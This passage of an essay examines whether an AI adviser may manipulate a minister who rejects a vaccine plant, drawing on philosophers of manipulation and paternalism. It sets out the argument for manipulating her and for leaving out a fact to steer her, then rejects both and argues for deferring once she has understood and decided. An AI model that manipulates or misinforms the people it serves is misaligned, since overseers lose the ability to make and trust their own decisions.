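3. Manipulation is only a pro tanto wrong, so stronger considerations can outweigh it.
4. The lives that the plant would save outweigh it here.
5. The adviser may therefore manipulate her.

An example in the Stanford entry supports the third premise. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation were wrong whatever the consequences, he would have to let the bomb explode, which few people would accept.

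One explanation is that Irving commits a pro tanto wrong but saves enough lives to justify it. On this view, he should prefer an honest method if one would work. Another is that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that we presume it is wrong but the presumption can fail completely. In that case, Irving does nothing wrong and has no moral reason to look for an honest method. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas by holding that the presumption fails in some settings, plausibly including games and drama, but that manipulation remains a pro tanto wrong elsewhere. The third premise seems safe because the adviser needs to claim only that manipulation isn't always wrong on balance.

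### Is the minister like the bomber?

Unlike the bomber, who has no right to keep her secret, the minister has a right to refuse the plant. Parmer discusses a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert thinks nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer suggests this is because the hostage taker has forfeited his claim not to be manipulated, just as he has forfeited his claim not to be locked up.

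This comparison gives a rough test. The police may lock up the bomber, but nobody thinks an adviser may lock the minister in her office until she signs, however good the plant is. She has forfeited nothing, because her job is to consider proposals and reject some of them, even if she does it badly.

A defender of the argument could replace the bomber with an innocent witness who knows where the bomb is but is too frightened to say. Like the official, she hasn't forfeited her right to decide, but most people would probably let Irving manipulate her to save a city. This shows that the official's right to decide doesn't settle whether an adviser may manipulate them. The answer also depends on how much is at stake and how sure the adviser can be.

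Irving knows that the bomb exists and that finding it will save lives, but the plant's benefit depends on how likely an epidemic is. Suppose an epidemic would kill 12,000 people and the plant would save half of them. If the chance of an epidemic is 5%, the plant saves 300 lives on average, at about 1.3 million each. If the chance is 40%, it saves 2,400, at about 170,000 each. The money might save more lives if the minister spent it on cancer scans. The fourth premise therefore depends on a forecast that her officials can't check, and on a judgment about competing uses of public money that is her job to make.

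### Has argument really failed?

Galley describes a lecturer named David, on his way to give a talk about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David considers showing her his evidence but decides she is incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that David is being paternalistic, even though he does nothing to her, because he substitutes his judgment of her competence for her own. In Galley's view, David should treat her belief as an error she could correct, and there is a presumption that he should try to persuade her.

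An adviser can make the same mistake about the minister after giving her a full briefing, by concluding that reasons don't work on her when she has understood them and disagreed. If so, her refusal is evidence that the adviser is wrong. Suppose 90% of the projects it recommends are good, and that after a full briefing she accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad. Out of 100 recommendations, she refuses 18 good projects and 7 bad ones, so her refusal should reduce the adviser's confidence that a project is good from 90% to 72%. If she accepted good and bad projects equally often, her refusal should not change that confidence. But ministers often know things that their advisers don't, such as whether the health service could find staff for a new plant.

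An adviser has less reason to be certain once an informed person has heard its case and rejected it, so the second premise weakens the first.

Letting advisers manipulate people whenever they felt certain would be dangerous, because overconfident advisers would do it most often. In an invented example, 90 of 100 advisers are well calibrated and 10 are overconfident, and each takes part in 100 decisions. A well-calibrated adviser is certain that the minister is making a grave mistake in 2 of those decisions, and an overconfident one in 20. The well-calibrated advisers would then manipulate ministers 180 times in total and the overconfident ones 200 times, so more than half of the manipulation would come from advisers whose certainty meant little. A similar effect is likely wherever nobody else can check whether an adviser's certainty is justified.

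Manipulation is also rarely the only option left. The adviser can ask the minister to get a second opinion, offer to brief the finance minister while keeping her informed, or put its disagreement in writing. If an outbreak has already begun and she won't read the reports, the case for manipulating her is much stronger. But her officials can confirm the outbreak, and she would probably find it hard to ignore all of them. Manipulation might be justified in an emergency where none of this is possible. But the adviser would need to be right that it was in such an emergency, and an overconfident adviser would often mistakenly think it was.

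### Leaving out a misleading fact

The good-cause argument is more tempting when the manipulation is slight. Suppose the adviser knows that a similar plant abroad closed without producing a single dose, but because of a dispute over who owned the land, which has no bearing on the minister's decision. The adviser expects her to give the closure too much weight, so it doesn't tell her.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader sincerely believes her conclusion and gives good arguments for it, but deliberately hides a true fact because she fears it would mislead the listener. Hiding the fact is not manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect such omissions. For example, a salesman's customers know that he will leave things out, and a persuader with five minutes may have to keep to her best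 points.

Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong even though the persuader is trying to produce a true belief. The listener hasn't agreed to it, and it shows too little respect for his ability to think for himself and run his own life. It also fails Breakey's version of the disclosure test, the "sunlight test". Persuaders usually present their case as thorough, which helps make it convincing.

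This seems right about the foreign plant, since the adviser could mention the closure and explain the land dispute in two sentences. If the minister still thought the closure mattered, she might have a reason. Perhaps ownership of the site she has in mind is also disputed, which the adviser would not have learned if it had kept quiet.

### When to stop arguing

An adviser that may not manipulate the minister might keep arguing with her instead. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can also wrong her when the persuader distrusts her ability to recognise or weigh reasons, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. Suppose a woman decides, after months of thought, to stop chemotherapy, and her brother sends her survival statistics every morning. The figures are accurate and she is free to ignore them, but he is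 treating her as if she hadn't considered the decision.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong in such cases. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, argues that the persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. Galley thinks that Tsai's examples depend on features other than the giving of reasons, and that persuasion goes wrong when it has an "authoritative air", as when someone offers reasons but leaves no room to argue back. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people hold their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, so a persuader who ignores those reasons is insensitive.

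These objections apply fully to the minister's private life. If she tells the adviser to stop mentioning her smoking, it should stop. The objections are weaker for the vaccine plant because other people will bear the consequences, and she has a duty to hear evidence about those consequences. She may have personal reasons for refusing, such as embarrassment about changing her mind in public. The adviser can acknowledge this tactfully, but it needn't stay silent to spare her feelings.

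The adviser should stop arguing once the official has understood its case and answered it. If she says, "I accept that the chance is 5%, and I would still rather buy scanners," she has made a judgment about priorities that is hers to make, and repeating the forecast would be pointless. If she says that epidemics can't happen in a country with good hospitals, she is making a factual mistake, and the adviser should correct it even if she is tired of the subject.

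After that, the adviser should record its disagreement and raise the matter again only if something important changes. It could agree with her in advance on what would count, such as the estimated chance of an epidemic rising to 15% or the price of the plant falling by half. Without that agreement, it could use any minor development as a reason to raise the matter again.

Stopping can also be disrespectful if the adviser has decided that the official is beyond reason, as David did with Rebecca. She could find out why it stopped by asking it about the plant a week later. If it stopped out of respect for her decision, it would answer as fully as before.
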